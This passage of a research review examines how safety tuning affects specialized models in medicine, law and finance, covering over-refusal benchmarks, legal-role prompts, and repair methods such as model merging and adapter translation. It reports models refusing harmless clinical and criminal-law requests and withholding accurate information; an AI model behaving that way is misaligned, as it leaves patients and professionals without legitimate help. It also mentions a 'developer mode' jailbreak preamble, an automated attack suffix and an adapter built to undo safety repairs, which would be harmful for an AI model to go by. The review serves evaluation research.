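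In each round, the model answers about 8,200 prompts, and a judge labels the answers as accept, caution or refuse. The team first trains the model with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. It then continues with DPO, pairing each answer with one of the opposite quality. The version that does better on this combined score goes on to the next round:

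0.6 × safety score + 0.4 × (1 − share of harmless prompts not answered directly)

The safety score combines results on harmful prompts, where any refusal earns full marks, and harmless prompts, where a direct answer earns full marks. "Not answered directly" includes cautious responses as well as refusals.

In the main experiment, each model judged its own answers during training. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's assessment of the versions selected to continue, with safety scores out of 100. The "before" scores come from a separate set of test prompts.

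| Model | Safety, before | Safety, round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Harmless prompts not answered directly, round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62 | 67 | 67 | 81 | 19% | 7% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 70 | 73 | 74 | 19% | 17% | 28% |
| Meditron 8B | 57 | 78 | 82 | 82 | 81% | 55% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 56 | 59 | 59 | 62 | 17% | 17% | 18% |

The paper's headline safety improvement of up to 42% comes from Meditron's first round, when DPO raised the model's test score from 57 to 81. In the same round, the share of harmless prompts that Meditron failed to answer directly rose from 17% to 79%.

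A model that refused every prompt would score about as well on safety as the aligned models. It would get about 78, because roughly 78% of the prompts are harmful. After five rounds, only Llama 3B and Meditron scored higher than that, by three or four points. Patients' questions are mostly harmless, so a model that refused everything would be much less useful in a clinic than its safety score suggests.

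However, safety and over-caution did not always rise together. Between the first and third rounds, Llama 3B refused fewer harmless prompts while its safety score stayed the same. Its refusals of harmless prompts rose again only later, when its safety score jumped by 14 points. Meditron's refusals fell partway back toward their earlier level after the first round, while its safety score rose slightly.

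The choice of judge mattered at least as much as the number of rounds. After five rounds with an untrained Llama 3B as the judge, Meditron failed to give a direct answer to only 21% of the harmless prompts, but its safety score was 70, compared with 82 when it judged its own answers. Some models were also poor judges of their own caution, and a model that can't recognize its over-caution has little chance of training it away. By its own labels, Llama 8B held back on 74% of harmless prompts, compared with 28% by GPT-4o-mini's labels. For Mistral, the figures were 0% and 18%.

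This is good evidence that safety tuning can cause over-caution in medicine, even when about a fifth of the training prompts are harmless and direct answers to them are rewarded. It is weaker evidence of how over-cautious a typical assistant is. All four models were small, and their developers had already trained them to follow instructions, so the results apply to extra safety tuning, not alignment from the start. Nghiem and colleagues also did not check whether any answer was medically correct.

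### Misjudging a treatment without refusing

A model can answer every question and still be badly calibrated. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this on the work of molecular tumor boards, groups of specialists who match cancer treatments to the mutations in a patient's tumor. The researchers wrote 500 fictional lung cancer cases, each with a proposed treatment, and asked models to label the treatment as supported, partly supported, unsupported or impossible to judge from the information given.

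Sixty of the cases are labeled partly supported because the drug suits the mutation, but the patient is very frail or has already had many treatments. An oncologist should look at these cases again before going ahead. The team tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with four kinds of prompt each. Every prompt explained the label, but the models failed to use it in 83% to 100% of the cases where it applied.

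Ashrafi and colleagues call this "clinical over-refusal", but in their most accurate setup, which used a step-by-step checklist, about half of the errors were not cautious enough. GPT-4o was too cautious about 29 of the 60 treatments, which it called unsupported, and not cautious enough about the other 31, which it called fully supported. Its main problem seems to have been the middle category rather than a general bias towards "no".

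The study's safety score partly hides the problem. In these cases, any label other than "supported" gets credit, so rejecting a suitable drug scores the same as giving the right answer. GPT-4o with the checklist scored 90 out of 100 for safety but labeled none of the partly supported cases correctly.

The team's alternative, a set of fixed rules with no language model, missed only 6.7% of these cases. The comparison favors the rules because the same researchers designed both the rules and the labels. One oncologist agreed with the labels on all 50 cases in a sample and another on 34, with most of the disagreement over whether a case contained enough information. The study also didn't test any model before alignment.

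### The case for caution

Some caution is appropriate in medical answers because a model can't examine the patient and often has only part of the history. GPT-4o should have been more cautious in the 60 tumor-board cases that lacked an essential fact, such as the stage of the cancer. It correctly labeled only 12% of them "insufficient information" with a plain prompt, and 58% with the checklist.

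Zolfaghari (2026), in *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations*, argues that hedging is a sign of safety. The study put 300 questions from worried parents, some real and some invented, to two Llama models and Mistral 7B. A program scored each answer out of 15, and answers with more hedging phrases scored higher (r = 0.68). All answers with at least two hedging phrases referred the parents to a professional, and none gave an inappropriate diagnosis. Of the other answers, 94% referred the parents to a professional and 9% gave an inappropriate diagnosis.

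Much of that correlation comes from the scoring. Answers can get up to 3 of the 15 points for hedging phrases, and a phrase such as "should consult" can also earn the 5 points for referring the parents to a professional. The models were also instructed to hedge, avoid diagnoses and recommend a pediatrician every time, so an answer that followed one instruction probably followed the others. Few answers were heavily hedged. The averages imply fewer than 100 hedging phrases in all 900 answers, so at most 48 answers had two or more.

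The comparison between models suggests the opposite. Mistral hedged most and referred every parent to a professional, but it also gave inappropriate diagnoses most often, in 13% of its answers compared with 6% and 8% for the two Llama models.

It is also doubtful that the program measured useful hedging. Zolfaghari's example phrases are disclaimers, such as "I am not a doctor", which a model can attach to any answer, however sure it should be. An answer like "This could be an ear infection, but a stiff neck would suggest something worse" contains information about uncertainty but none of those disclaimers. The program also found no answers that identified an emergency, although it searched for words as common as "urgent" and "immediately". That suggests a fault in the program at least as much as in the models.

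Worse, the scoring could penalize accurate answers. Models often told parents that a child's symptoms sounded like a febrile seizure, a fit brought on by fever. Zolfaghari counts this as an inappropriate diagnosis even when it is technically accurate, because a parent's message rarely contains enough information to confirm it. That rule is reasonable for a doctor, but a developer who trained a model on this score would be teaching it to withhold correct and possibly reassuring information.

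### Does accuracy fall?

*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) provides the most evidence on wrong answers and covers 15 languages. GPT-4o wrote questions from pages on MedlinePlus, a US government health site with professional translations, and health professionals reviewed the questions. Harmless questions with alarming phrases, such as "kill cancer cells", tested for over-refusal. A separate set of multiple-choice questions tested knowledge of medical facts.

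The table gives results for five of the 13 models. The high-resource group has eight languages, including English, Hindi and Arabic. The middle group is Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, and the low-resource group is Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali.

| Model | Refused, high | Refused, middle | Refused, low | Correct, high | Correct, middle | Correct, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 76% | 60% | 59% |
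| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 80% | 61% | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0% | 7.4% | 4.2% | 70% | 56% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 77% | 64% | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.4% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 76% | 68% | 63% |

In low-resource languages, the models' accuracy fell much more than their refusal rates rose. Refusal rates were at most 4.5 points higher than in high-resource languages across all 13 models, while accuracy was 8 to 35 points lower in 12 of them. The exception, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, supposedly did better in Swahili and Hausa than in English and the other high-resource languages, which looks like an error. Rewording the questions in everyday language made almost no difference, so informal phrasing was not the problem.

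Ghosh and colleagues also told the models to say so if they were unsure of an answer. Every model did this least often in the low-resource languages, where there was more reason for doubt. The rate for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini fell from 91% in the middle group of languages to 25% in the low-resource group. A Hausa speaker is therefore more likely to get a confident wrong answer than a refusal, which suggests that the models are not cautious enough in such languages.

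*CLINIC* tested only finished models, so its results don't show that alignment made the answers wrong. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 physician-validated conversations and, according to Zhang and colleagues, focuses more on the quality of answers than on refusals. That makes it better suited to finding medical errors than the tests above, and developers could run it before and after alignment.

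The indirect evidence suggests any loss of accuracy is small. General knowledge scores barely changed after refusal training in the RefusEU experiment. Contrastive refinement lowered Llama 3 8B's science score, but those questions weren't medical.

Meditron would suit a direct test because its caution changed so much in one round of tuning. Researchers could give it medical questions with known answers before and after that round. They would need many questions, because if the tuned model held back as often as it did on the harmless *CARES* prompts, only about a fifth would be left to compare.

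## Does alignment weaken legal and financial answers?

Alignment makes some small models refuse ordinary criminal-law work, and in one experiment extra safety tuning lowered a model's score on financial questions. There is almost no other evidence on whether alignment makes legal or financial answers less accurate. Current chatbots give legal advice freely, and experts who review their answers complain more about missing facts and warnings than about refusals.

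### Criminal-law work on small models

Courts and law firms often can't send confidential case files to a commercial chatbot, so some run small open-weight models on their own machines. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues tested four such models in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (June 2026). They wanted to see whether the models would help with the violent and sexual subjects common in criminal files, and used 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts from five categories, including violence, sex and illegal acts.

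Each model answered every prompt with and without a short introduction. In one version of the introduction, the user claimed to be a defense lawyer with a client to represent. In another, the user claimed to be legal counsel at a national supreme court. The team adapted that wording from prompts that a real court uses. A third version was a jailbreak stating that the model was in developer mode and that content restrictions did not apply.

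The October version, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, improved refusal detection by adding a language model to judge the responses. It also replaced the original 30 real documents with 1,652 paragraphs from 200 criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The models had to extract key information from these paragraphs. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused, without and then with the supreme-court introduction.

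| Model | OR-Bench, English | OR-Bench, French | OR-Bench, German | Judgments, English | Judgments, French | Judgments, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3 → 13.2 | 16.8 → 46.9 | 16.5 → 53.3 | 18.8 → 69.0 | 12.5 → 23.4 | 25.6 → 28.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7 → 21.8 | 6.3 → 12.7 | 4.0 → 7.4 | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.4 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6 → 12.2 | 1.4 → 25.1 | 1.9 → 3.5 | 1.4 → 3.9 | 1.1 → 19.3 | 0.8 → 2.5 |
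| Qwen3 8B | 2.2 → 2.6 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.3 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.4 |

The researchers report that stating a legal role raised refusals by a factor of 2 to 20. Increases near the top of that range occurred in cases like Apertus in French, where refusals rose 18-fold from a very low base. Across all the English OR-Bench prompts, the two legal roles raised refusals by a factor of only 1.2 to 2.6. For example, the lawyer introduction raised Llama's refusal rate from 7.2% to 11.1%.

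They also conclude that the effect is weaker in German than in French, but on the OR-Bench prompts this is clearly true only of Apertus. Llama's refusals rose more in German than in French on those prompts, but much less in German on the judgments. Llama's most alarming result, 69% of paragraphs refused, is for English text, which was presumably translated, since the court does not work in English. A Swiss court that used Llama in French or German would see a smaller increase, but Llama would still refuse about a quarter of its requests.

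Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that harmless prompts on these subjects are already close to what the models learned to refuse, and that a claim of authority is enough to make the models refuse some of them, though they don't claim to know why. Campbell and colleagues suspected that learned distrust caused the similar effect they saw in security work. If distrust were the whole explanation here, an obvious jailbreak should cause at least as many refusals as a legal role. The jailbreak did in Llama, where refusals rose to 27.5%, but in Gemma and Apertus it caused fewer refusals than either legal role.

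The design provides good evidence that the introductions caused the extra refusals. Each prompt served as its own control, and the models ran locally, so no provider's filter could have affected the results. Rewording the introductions changed the size of the effect but not its direction. However, every version claimed a legal role. Without a neutral introduction of similar length, such as one from a baker, the experiment can't show that legal authority matters more than any other preamble. It also didn't test the models before alignment or check whether their answers were correct.

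A professional role doesn't always make models more cautious, either. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), 41 models advised consulting a professional in 95% of mental health answers to patients and caregivers, but in only 66% when a clinician described the same cases. A court with this problem could easily switch to Qwen3, which hardly refused anything with or without an introduction.

### Training on a written code of conduct

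Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on accuracy in *PolicyAlign*. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to follow professional rules, which they rewrote as instructions to a model. They used the American Bar Association's model rules for law and, for finance, the code of the CFA Institute, which certifies investment professionals.

A stronger model first writes requests that would break the policy. Qwen then answers each one twice, once with the policy in its prompt and once without. PolicyAlign keeps the requests where the policy makes the most difference, using the score

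s = average log P(answer without policy) − average log P(answer with policy)

Both averages are per token and use the probabilities of the model that can't see the policy. If they are −0.5 and −2.0, the score is 1.5, which means the policy-guided answer is very unlikely under that model and the model can learn a lot from it. If they are −0.5 and −0.7, the score is 0.2, and the model would learn little from the request.

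In the last step, the model generates answers without being given the policy, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards those of a copy that is given the policy. The model therefore trains on its own answers, a form of on-policy training, whereas the SFT model in the comparison was trained on safe answers written by another model.

The table shows the results for finance, and for a separate run on a general safety policy.

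| Policy | Test | Before | After SFT | After PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Harmless requests answered in full | 99.9% | 85.6% | 99.3% |
| Finance | FinanceBench, questions on company filings | 42.0% | 35.3% | 42.0% |
| General | XSTest, harmless questions answered in full | 94.4% | 81.6% | 88.8% |
| General | MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 51.7% | 46.0% | 51.3% |
| General | MATH500, competition math | 53.4% | 40.4% | 54.2% |

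For law, the model answered 98.5% of harmless requests after PolicyAlign and got 42.0% of four-option law exam questions right. Wu and colleagues report that PolicyAlign avoided a loss of legal ability that SFT caused, but they show the size of that loss only in a chart.

Most of the drop on FinanceBench may come from the model refusing questions it could answer. After SFT, it fully answered about 14% fewer harmless financial requests. If it also refused 14% of the FinanceBench questions, and would have got 42% of those right, refusals would account for 6 of the 6.7 points lost. The published accuracy doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers. If the team used FinanceBench's public set of 150 questions, the drop is only 10 questions and could also be due to chance.

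The falls in general knowledge and math make a real loss from SFT more believable. A medical version of the experiment also supports this. Accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 58.9% to 45.95% after SFT and to 57.3% after PolicyAlign. This would be stronger evidence of lost accuracy than any of the medical studies in the previous section, but the SFT score is identical to the one on MMLU-Pro, so one of them may be a copying error.

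PolicyAlign clearly did less damage than SFT, as earlier evidence on on-policy training suggested it would. But the model was small and already aligned, as in the medical tuning experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, so the result applies only to extra safety tuning.

### Refusals of harmless questions

Without extra tuning, models seldom refuse textbook questions about law and finance. For *TRIDENT*, Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,635 prompts that violate professional codes in finance, law or medicine, such as a request to hide a conflict of interest from clients. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, so they also gave the models 2,000 harmless questions in each field. No model refused more than 1.1% of them.

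The harmless legal questions require the correct summary of a court's ruling, and the financial ones require calculations from company reports. Almost nothing in them sounds dangerous, so they can't show how models respond to a defense lawyer's question about a stabbing.

The harmful prompts are closer to real work, and a few look legitimate. One is a request for a memo telling a legal team to be especially aggressive in cross-examination, to unsettle the witnesses. The reference answer is a refusal on the grounds that such tactics breach courtroom decorum, but unsettling a witness is a fairly normal aim of cross-examination. The people who labeled the prompts had taken courses in the field but did not need a professional license. A developer who tuned a model to score well on *TRIDENT* could therefore make it less useful to a trial lawyer. Wu and colleagues measured safety with the benchmark,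 so some of PolicyAlign's improvement may consist of refusals like this one.

Models also withhold help when a user wants to get around a rule, even a bad one. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), models gave practical help in only 24.6% of cases where the rule was unjust, absurd or illegitimate. They refused 59.6% of the time when the help required no dangerous knowledge. But some of the other answers pointed users to legal channels, which may be what a good lawyer would do.

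### Disclaimers and referrals

No published study seems to measure hedging in legal or financial answers before and after alignment, but several safety standards encourage it. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, rates legal or financial advice without a disclaimer as unacceptable. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, treats personalized legal advice as a violation but allows general information, including how to file paperwork. A developer who relied on such rules would reward caution even when an answer didn't need it.

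Better standards also penalize empty caution. *WildSEEK* (2026) rewards a specific, prominent disclaimer when an answer stands in for professional judgment, and rewards leaving it out when it isn't warranted, as in an explanation of what a mortgage is. OpenAI (2025) gives the example, in the October 2025 version of its rules for model behavior, of a user who asks whether to buy a company's stock. The model should not simply reply that it isn't a licensed adviser. A good answer declines to give a verdict but explains that broad index funds suit most people better than single stocks, and offers to set out the case for and against the company.

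Newer models seem to give more legal advice than older ones. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, turned 65 US court decisions about unlicensed legal help into conversations in which a user describes a problem, such as a foreclosure or an immigration case, and makes three requests that only a lawyer may fulfill. Of 26,910 answers from 23 models, 58.4% contained legal advice, and 81.0% suggested a lawyer or a legal aid organization. A language model labeled the answers and agreed only moderately with human experts, so these rates are approximate.

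Newer models gave legal advice more often. They also referred users to lawyers less often, but that drop could be due to chance. Claude Fable 5 gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Between the two releases, Anthropic replaced its principle of avoiding specific legal advice with the ideal of a frank friend who has a lawyer's knowledge. This suggests the older model withheld advice it could have given, but Fable is also far more capable, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new principle.

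A company's terms of use don't reliably show how its models behave. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that OpenAI forbids users to obtain tailored advice that requires a license unless a licensed professional is involved. Yet OpenAI's models gave legal advice in 76.1% of answers on average, more than any other developer's in the audit. A revision of those terms in October 2025 set off rumors of a ban, but ChatGPT kept answering as before, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*.

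### Why some caution is correct

The right answer to a legal or financial question often depends on where the user lives. The British consumer organization Which? asked five chatbots about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini gave insurers' look-back period as 60 to 180 days, but UK insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. In the legal audit, 21 of the 23 models gave more advice when the user named a state. Naming the state indicates which law applies, so the models had better grounds for giving advice, though Escher and colleagues count this as a worse result.

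Users also leave out facts that would change the answer. Four attorneys each read ten of the audit's conversations, and one of their main complaints was that the chatbots did not ask for essential information. In immigration cases, some of the resulting advice would have made migrants more visible to officials who wanted to deport them.

Investment advice has a similar weakness. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models based their recommendations mainly on how much risk clients said they would tolerate. Financial rules also require an adviser to consider how much a client can afford to lose, given income, savings and when the client will need the money. A client who enjoys risk but needs a house deposit next year should not put that money into stocks. By contrast, *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that following models' advice would lead most people to save more, diversify and hold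 fewer stocks as they age, which is broadly what economists recommend. But neither study compares models before and after alignment.

Many US states also allow only licensed lawyers to apply the law to a particular person's situation, though anyone may explain it in general terms. Clients can sue a lawyer for malpractice and expect confidentiality, while chatbot users have neither protection. Licensing rules also shield lawyers from competition. Escher and colleagues cite evidence that lawyers file more complaints about unlicensed practice than consumers do.

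A disclaimer can have legal value even if it tells the user nothing new. After a federal court ruled in 1999 that a program for writing wills amounted to practicing law, Texas exempted software that carries a disclaimer. A court is now considering whether a chatbot can practice law. The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's help with dozens of court filings, and OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person.

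Chatbots are often not cautious enough. In September 2025, Which? asked six AI tools how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice without pointing out that the limit is £20,000. Many of the tools' legal answers also didn't recommend seeking professional advice.

The most useful form of caution is often a request for missing details before answering. When Which? later asked five tools how much it could borrow for a mortgage, all of them prompted for salary before giving a figure, and three also prompted for the deposit.

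## What does it cost to make a specialized model safe again?

Repeating safety tuning on a specialized model lowered its skill by up to about four points in the clearest experiment. Merging the model with an aligned one lowered it by less than half a point. Both results come from two small models, one medical and one financial. Few studies have checked whether a repaired model still answers legitimate specialist requests.

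A hospital may want a model that knows medicine and runs on its own machines, so that patient data never leaves the building. To build one, a developer trains an aligned model further on medical text. This produces a domain model but can weaken its safe behavior, so the developer repeats the safety tuning. This second tuning, known as re-alignment, changes the weights again and can remove some of the medical knowledge. Most studies test only one of these steps.

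### Does specialization weaken safe behavior?

In *SoSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested models on 3,000 requests for dangerous help in six sciences, such as making explosives or controlled drugs. Six open domain-specific models gave harmful answers to between 59% and 92% of the requests. The researchers conclude that domain models offer "no added safety". They suggest that specialization erodes alignment in some models, while others start from an unaligned base and receive too little safety tuning.

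The benchmark can't confirm either explanation because it doesn't compare each domain model with the model it came from. General open models also did badly, with rates from 35% to 88%. The prompt selection may also have made small models look worse, because the team dropped scientific terms that never drew a harmful answer from any of three small models. One of those three was Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of some of the domain models.

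*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* compared each of 14 medical models with its general counterpart on 270 harmful instructions for a simulated care robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. The medical model was safer in seven of the 14 pairs. On average, the medical models' rate of unethical responses was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.45).

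Whether a specialized model was safer than its counterpart varied by developer. The UltraMedical models were safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion. Most of the pairs were based on Llama, and every Llama model in the study responded unethically to more than 60% of the instructions. Many of these models therefore had little safe behavior to lose.

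The same study found no overall link across its 72 models between obeying harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones, but it found a strong link within two companies' models. Among seven Claude models, those that obeyed fewer harmful instructions tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation −0.89). Seven Gemini models showed the same pattern (−0.82). A developer that makes its own model more cautious may therefore face a trade-off that doesn't appear when all the models are compared. The study doesn't report how over-refusal compared within the 14 medical pairs, so it doesn't show whether specialization changed it.

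Whether a domain model counts as unsafe also depends on the test. The smaller MedGemma responded unethically to more than 80% of the robot instructions, but *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) found that a later model of the same size, MedGemma 1.5, refused 99% of unsafe questions from patients. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a medical version of Llama 2 refused all 100 plainly worded harmful requests. An automated attack that searches for extra text to make a model comply still succeeded against it 31% of the time.

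### How merging works

A developer can make a domain model safe by tuning it again, or by merging it with a model that is already aligned. Merging needs three models with the same architecture: a pretrained base, a domain model trained from that base, and an aligned assistant trained from it separately. Subtracting the base's weights from each of the other two gives a domain difference and an alignment difference. The merged model is

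merged = base + α × (domain − base) + β × (aligned − base)

where α and β set how much of each difference to add.

Suppose the models had only two weights:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Domain model | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Aligned model | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Domain difference | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Alignment difference | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Merged, α = β = 1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Merged, α = 1, β = 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.35 |

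Both kinds of training raised the first weight, so the merged model keeps both changes and moves further than either model did. They moved the second weight in opposite directions. With α and β at full strength, these changes almost cancel, leaving only +0.1, and the merged model may lose some medical ability and some safety. Halving β preserves more of the domain training but less of the alignment. Setting both α and β to 0.5 gives a plain average of the two models.

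No formula can give the second weight a value that suits both models. Merging works well only if such conflicts are rare or affect weights that matter little, and developers have to test for that.

### Merging compared with more tuning

*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) introduced this method as MergeAlign. The researchers used medicine and finance versions of Llama 3 8B and took the alignment difference from Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. The best values they tried were α = β = 1. Each merge took three or four minutes on one graphics processor.

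For comparison, the researchers tuned the same domain models with DPO and with ORPO, a similar method that needs no reference model. For both, they used 7,000 examples from HH-RLHF. To save computing power, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. They also tried Slerp, which blends the full weights of two models along a curve.

In the table, skill is the average score on five tests in the field. The safety columns give the share of answers that a classifier judged safe, first on 659 prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers, then on 3,021 prompts from the BeaverTails dataset.

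| Version | Medical skill | Medical safety | Financial skill | Financial safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 3 | 51.6 | 22.6 / 70.9 | 68.9 | 22.6 / 70.9 |
| Meta's aligned Llama 3 | 58.1 | 98.8 / 99.3 | 70.8 | 98.8 / 99.3 |
| Domain model | 61.4 | 29.7 / 67.8 | 74.5 | 53.0 / 79.7 |
| Domain model after ORPO | 59.8 | 45.8 / 81.5 | 74.1 | 49.6 / 83.7 |
| Domain model after DPO | 59.5 | 39.6 / 68.5 | 70.4 | 35.1 / 68.5 |
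| Slerp | 62.2 | 92.3 / 95.5 | 73.2 | 92.4 / 96.3 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3 / 99.7 | 74.1 | 97.9 / 99.7 |

MergeAlign made both domain models about as safe as Meta's assistant and kept nearly all of their average skill. Tuning reduced skill more and did much less for safety. DPO lowered the finance model's skill by 4.1 points, which left it slightly worse at finance than the general assistant, and also made it less safe on both tests.

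The comparison makes merging look better than it should, because Meta's aligned model already had a large company's alignment training, while the tuned models learned from 7,000 examples. The researchers also tried stronger tuning on the medical model. Training all of its weights with ORPO raised its BeaverTails score to 89.6 but lowered its medical skill to 58.6. Switching to a dataset with more informative answers, while still training only an adapter, gave 86.1 for safety and 60.3 for skill. More extensive tuning therefore led to a greater loss of skill, and better data reduced that loss.

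The domain models had apparently never been aligned, since merging treats the domain model and the aligned model as trained separately from the same base. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how much capability a specialized model loses through safety tuning, but not about how specialization weakens alignment.

Some skills changed much more than the averages. After merging, the finance model's score fell from 74.4 to 67.6 on questions about company reports and from 63.6 to 58.2 on recognizing names in financial text. It rose from 65.6 to 74.3 on judging whether financial news was positive or negative. Meta's assistant was weaker than the specialist on the first two tasks and stronger on the third, so the merged model seems to have taken on some of the assistant's weaknesses along with its strengths. For a bank that needs a model to read company reports, the relevant loss is 6.8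 points, much larger than the average loss of 0.4.

The study also tested safety only with general prompts, not ones about misuse of medicine or finance. It didn't measure over-refusal either, so a merged model could get every score in the table and still refuse to discuss overdoses with a toxicologist.

Merging also failed for a Qwen math model. Adding the alignment difference made it worse at math and less safe, although the same procedure made a Qwen coding model safer with little effect on its code. The researchers suggest that mathematical reasoning is more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Results from merging across languages don't settle this, because those tests covered different skills.

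Other evidence on capability loss from tuning is less direct. Wu and colleagues started from a general assistant, and Nghiem and colleagues tuned a medical model but didn't measure its medical accuracy. Results after code fine-tuning are mixed, which suggests that developers can't count on more tuning to recover lost skill.

Another approach is to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge. Jiang and colleagues tested two general models that had unlearned hazardous material in fields including biology and chemistry. For the larger one, Mixtral, harmful answers in biology fell from 79% to 57%, but the overall rate fell only from 81% to 78%. Both models lost little general knowledge, about a point, but gained almost no protection outside biology.

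### Repairing adapters that someone else trained

Many people download a LoRA adapter for law or medicine and add it to a base model rather than train a domain model themselves. They don't have access to the adapter's training data. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeWTral, a method for repairing such adapters.

A network called a translator learned from pairs of adapters in eight fields to turn the weights of an unsafe adapter into those of its safe partner. Each field had about ten adapters trained on specialist data alone, and a matching set trained on the same data plus safety examples. Once the translator is trained, a user can apply it to a new adapter without any safety or specialist data.

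Arazzi and colleagues compared two main designs. The cautious translator makes small changes and the aggressive one makes large ones. NeWTral combines them with a router, which chooses a value g between 0 and 1 for each block of weights:

repaired = (1 − g) × cautious + g × aggressive

Suppose the cautious translator changes a weight to 0.9 and the aggressive one changes it to 0.5. If g is 0.25, the repaired weight is 0.8. The router uses simple statistics, such as the average size of a block's weights, to estimate how much correction the block needs.

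The table averages the published results for seven base models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. "Similarity" measures how close the answers are in wording and meaning to those of the specialized model before repair.

| Version | Harmful requests answered | Similarity | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist data only | 70% | – | – |
| Specialist and safety data together | 1% | 89% | −2.8 points |
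| Cautious translator | 30% | 95% | −0.5 points |
| Aggressive translator | 13% | 67% | −23.0 points |
| NeWTral, combining both | 13% | 88% | −3.7 points |

The aggressive translator achieved safety by making adapters from different fields, such as law and chemistry, almost identical. The cosine similarity between adapters from different fields was 0.03 before repair, 0.09 after genuine safety training, and 0.91 after the aggressive translator.

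On Qwen2.5-7B, the aggressive translator's knowledge score dropped sharply in law and finance, but much of that drop may reflect a change of style rather than lost expertise. Across all eight fields, the same model's share of correct answers fell by only 1.7 points. The knowledge score seems to depend heavily on whether an answer resembles the specialist's, and the repaired model had switched to the tone of a general assistant.

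The damage was worse in other models. Mistral 7B's correct answers fell by 43 points after the aggressive translation. Arazzi and colleagues attribute the translator's losses to over-refusal, which would mean that most of them come from the model refusing tasks it can still do. With only 20 knowledge questions per field, the test is too small to measure the loss in law or finance precisely.

NeWTral worked less well on 14 adapters that the team downloaded from a public site. Coherent harmful answers fell from 49% to 35%. Twelve adapters improved and two got slightly worse. The method also can't stop a determined attacker. When the team designed an adapter to cancel the repair, the repaired model answered 85% of harmful requests, compared with 2.5% for the same adapter without the attack.

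### Can one correction work in every field?

Arazzi and colleagues argue that each adapter needs its own repair. They measured the weight changes that turned each unsafe adapter into its safe counterpart, and found that the changes for different fields were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. Three earlier methods that rely on a fixed safety reference left adapters answering 44% to 54% of harmful requests.

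This doesn't rule out a shared correction, because very different changes to the weights can produce the same behavior. MergeAlign made both the medicine and finance models safe by adding the same alignment difference to each. The NeWTral comparison didn't include this kind of merging.

SPECTRA, the method Chhabra and colleagues developed, also applies one correction to several fields. It starts with the original aligned model and averages its internal states on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction, r. SPECTRA then edits a weight matrix W in the domain model:

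new W = W + α r rᵀ Π W

Here Π keeps only the part of the matrix's output that is most active on harmful requests, and α sets the strength of the edit. If h is the original output, the new output is h + α(r · Πh)r. Suppose α is 0.5 and r is (1, 0). The edit then moves the output by 2 towards refusal for a harmful request with Πh = (4, 1), but by only 0.1 for a harmless one with Πh = (0.2, 1). The edit is permanent and needs no further training.

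In an early test without Π, adding the original model's refusal direction to the medical Llama 2 cut the success rate of the automated attack from 31% to 4%, while adding the medical model's own refusal direction at the same layer cut it only to 25%. The specialized model could apparently still respond to the original refusal signal, even though its own signal had become less effective. Chhabra and colleagues report that the full method preserved domain knowledge and hardly changed false refusals in medical, legal and financial models.

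### Guiding a specialist as it writes

Two other methods leave the domain model's weights unchanged and use a second, aligned model while the domain model generates its answer. The second model can come from a different model family, which helps when the domain model's own family has no aligned model.

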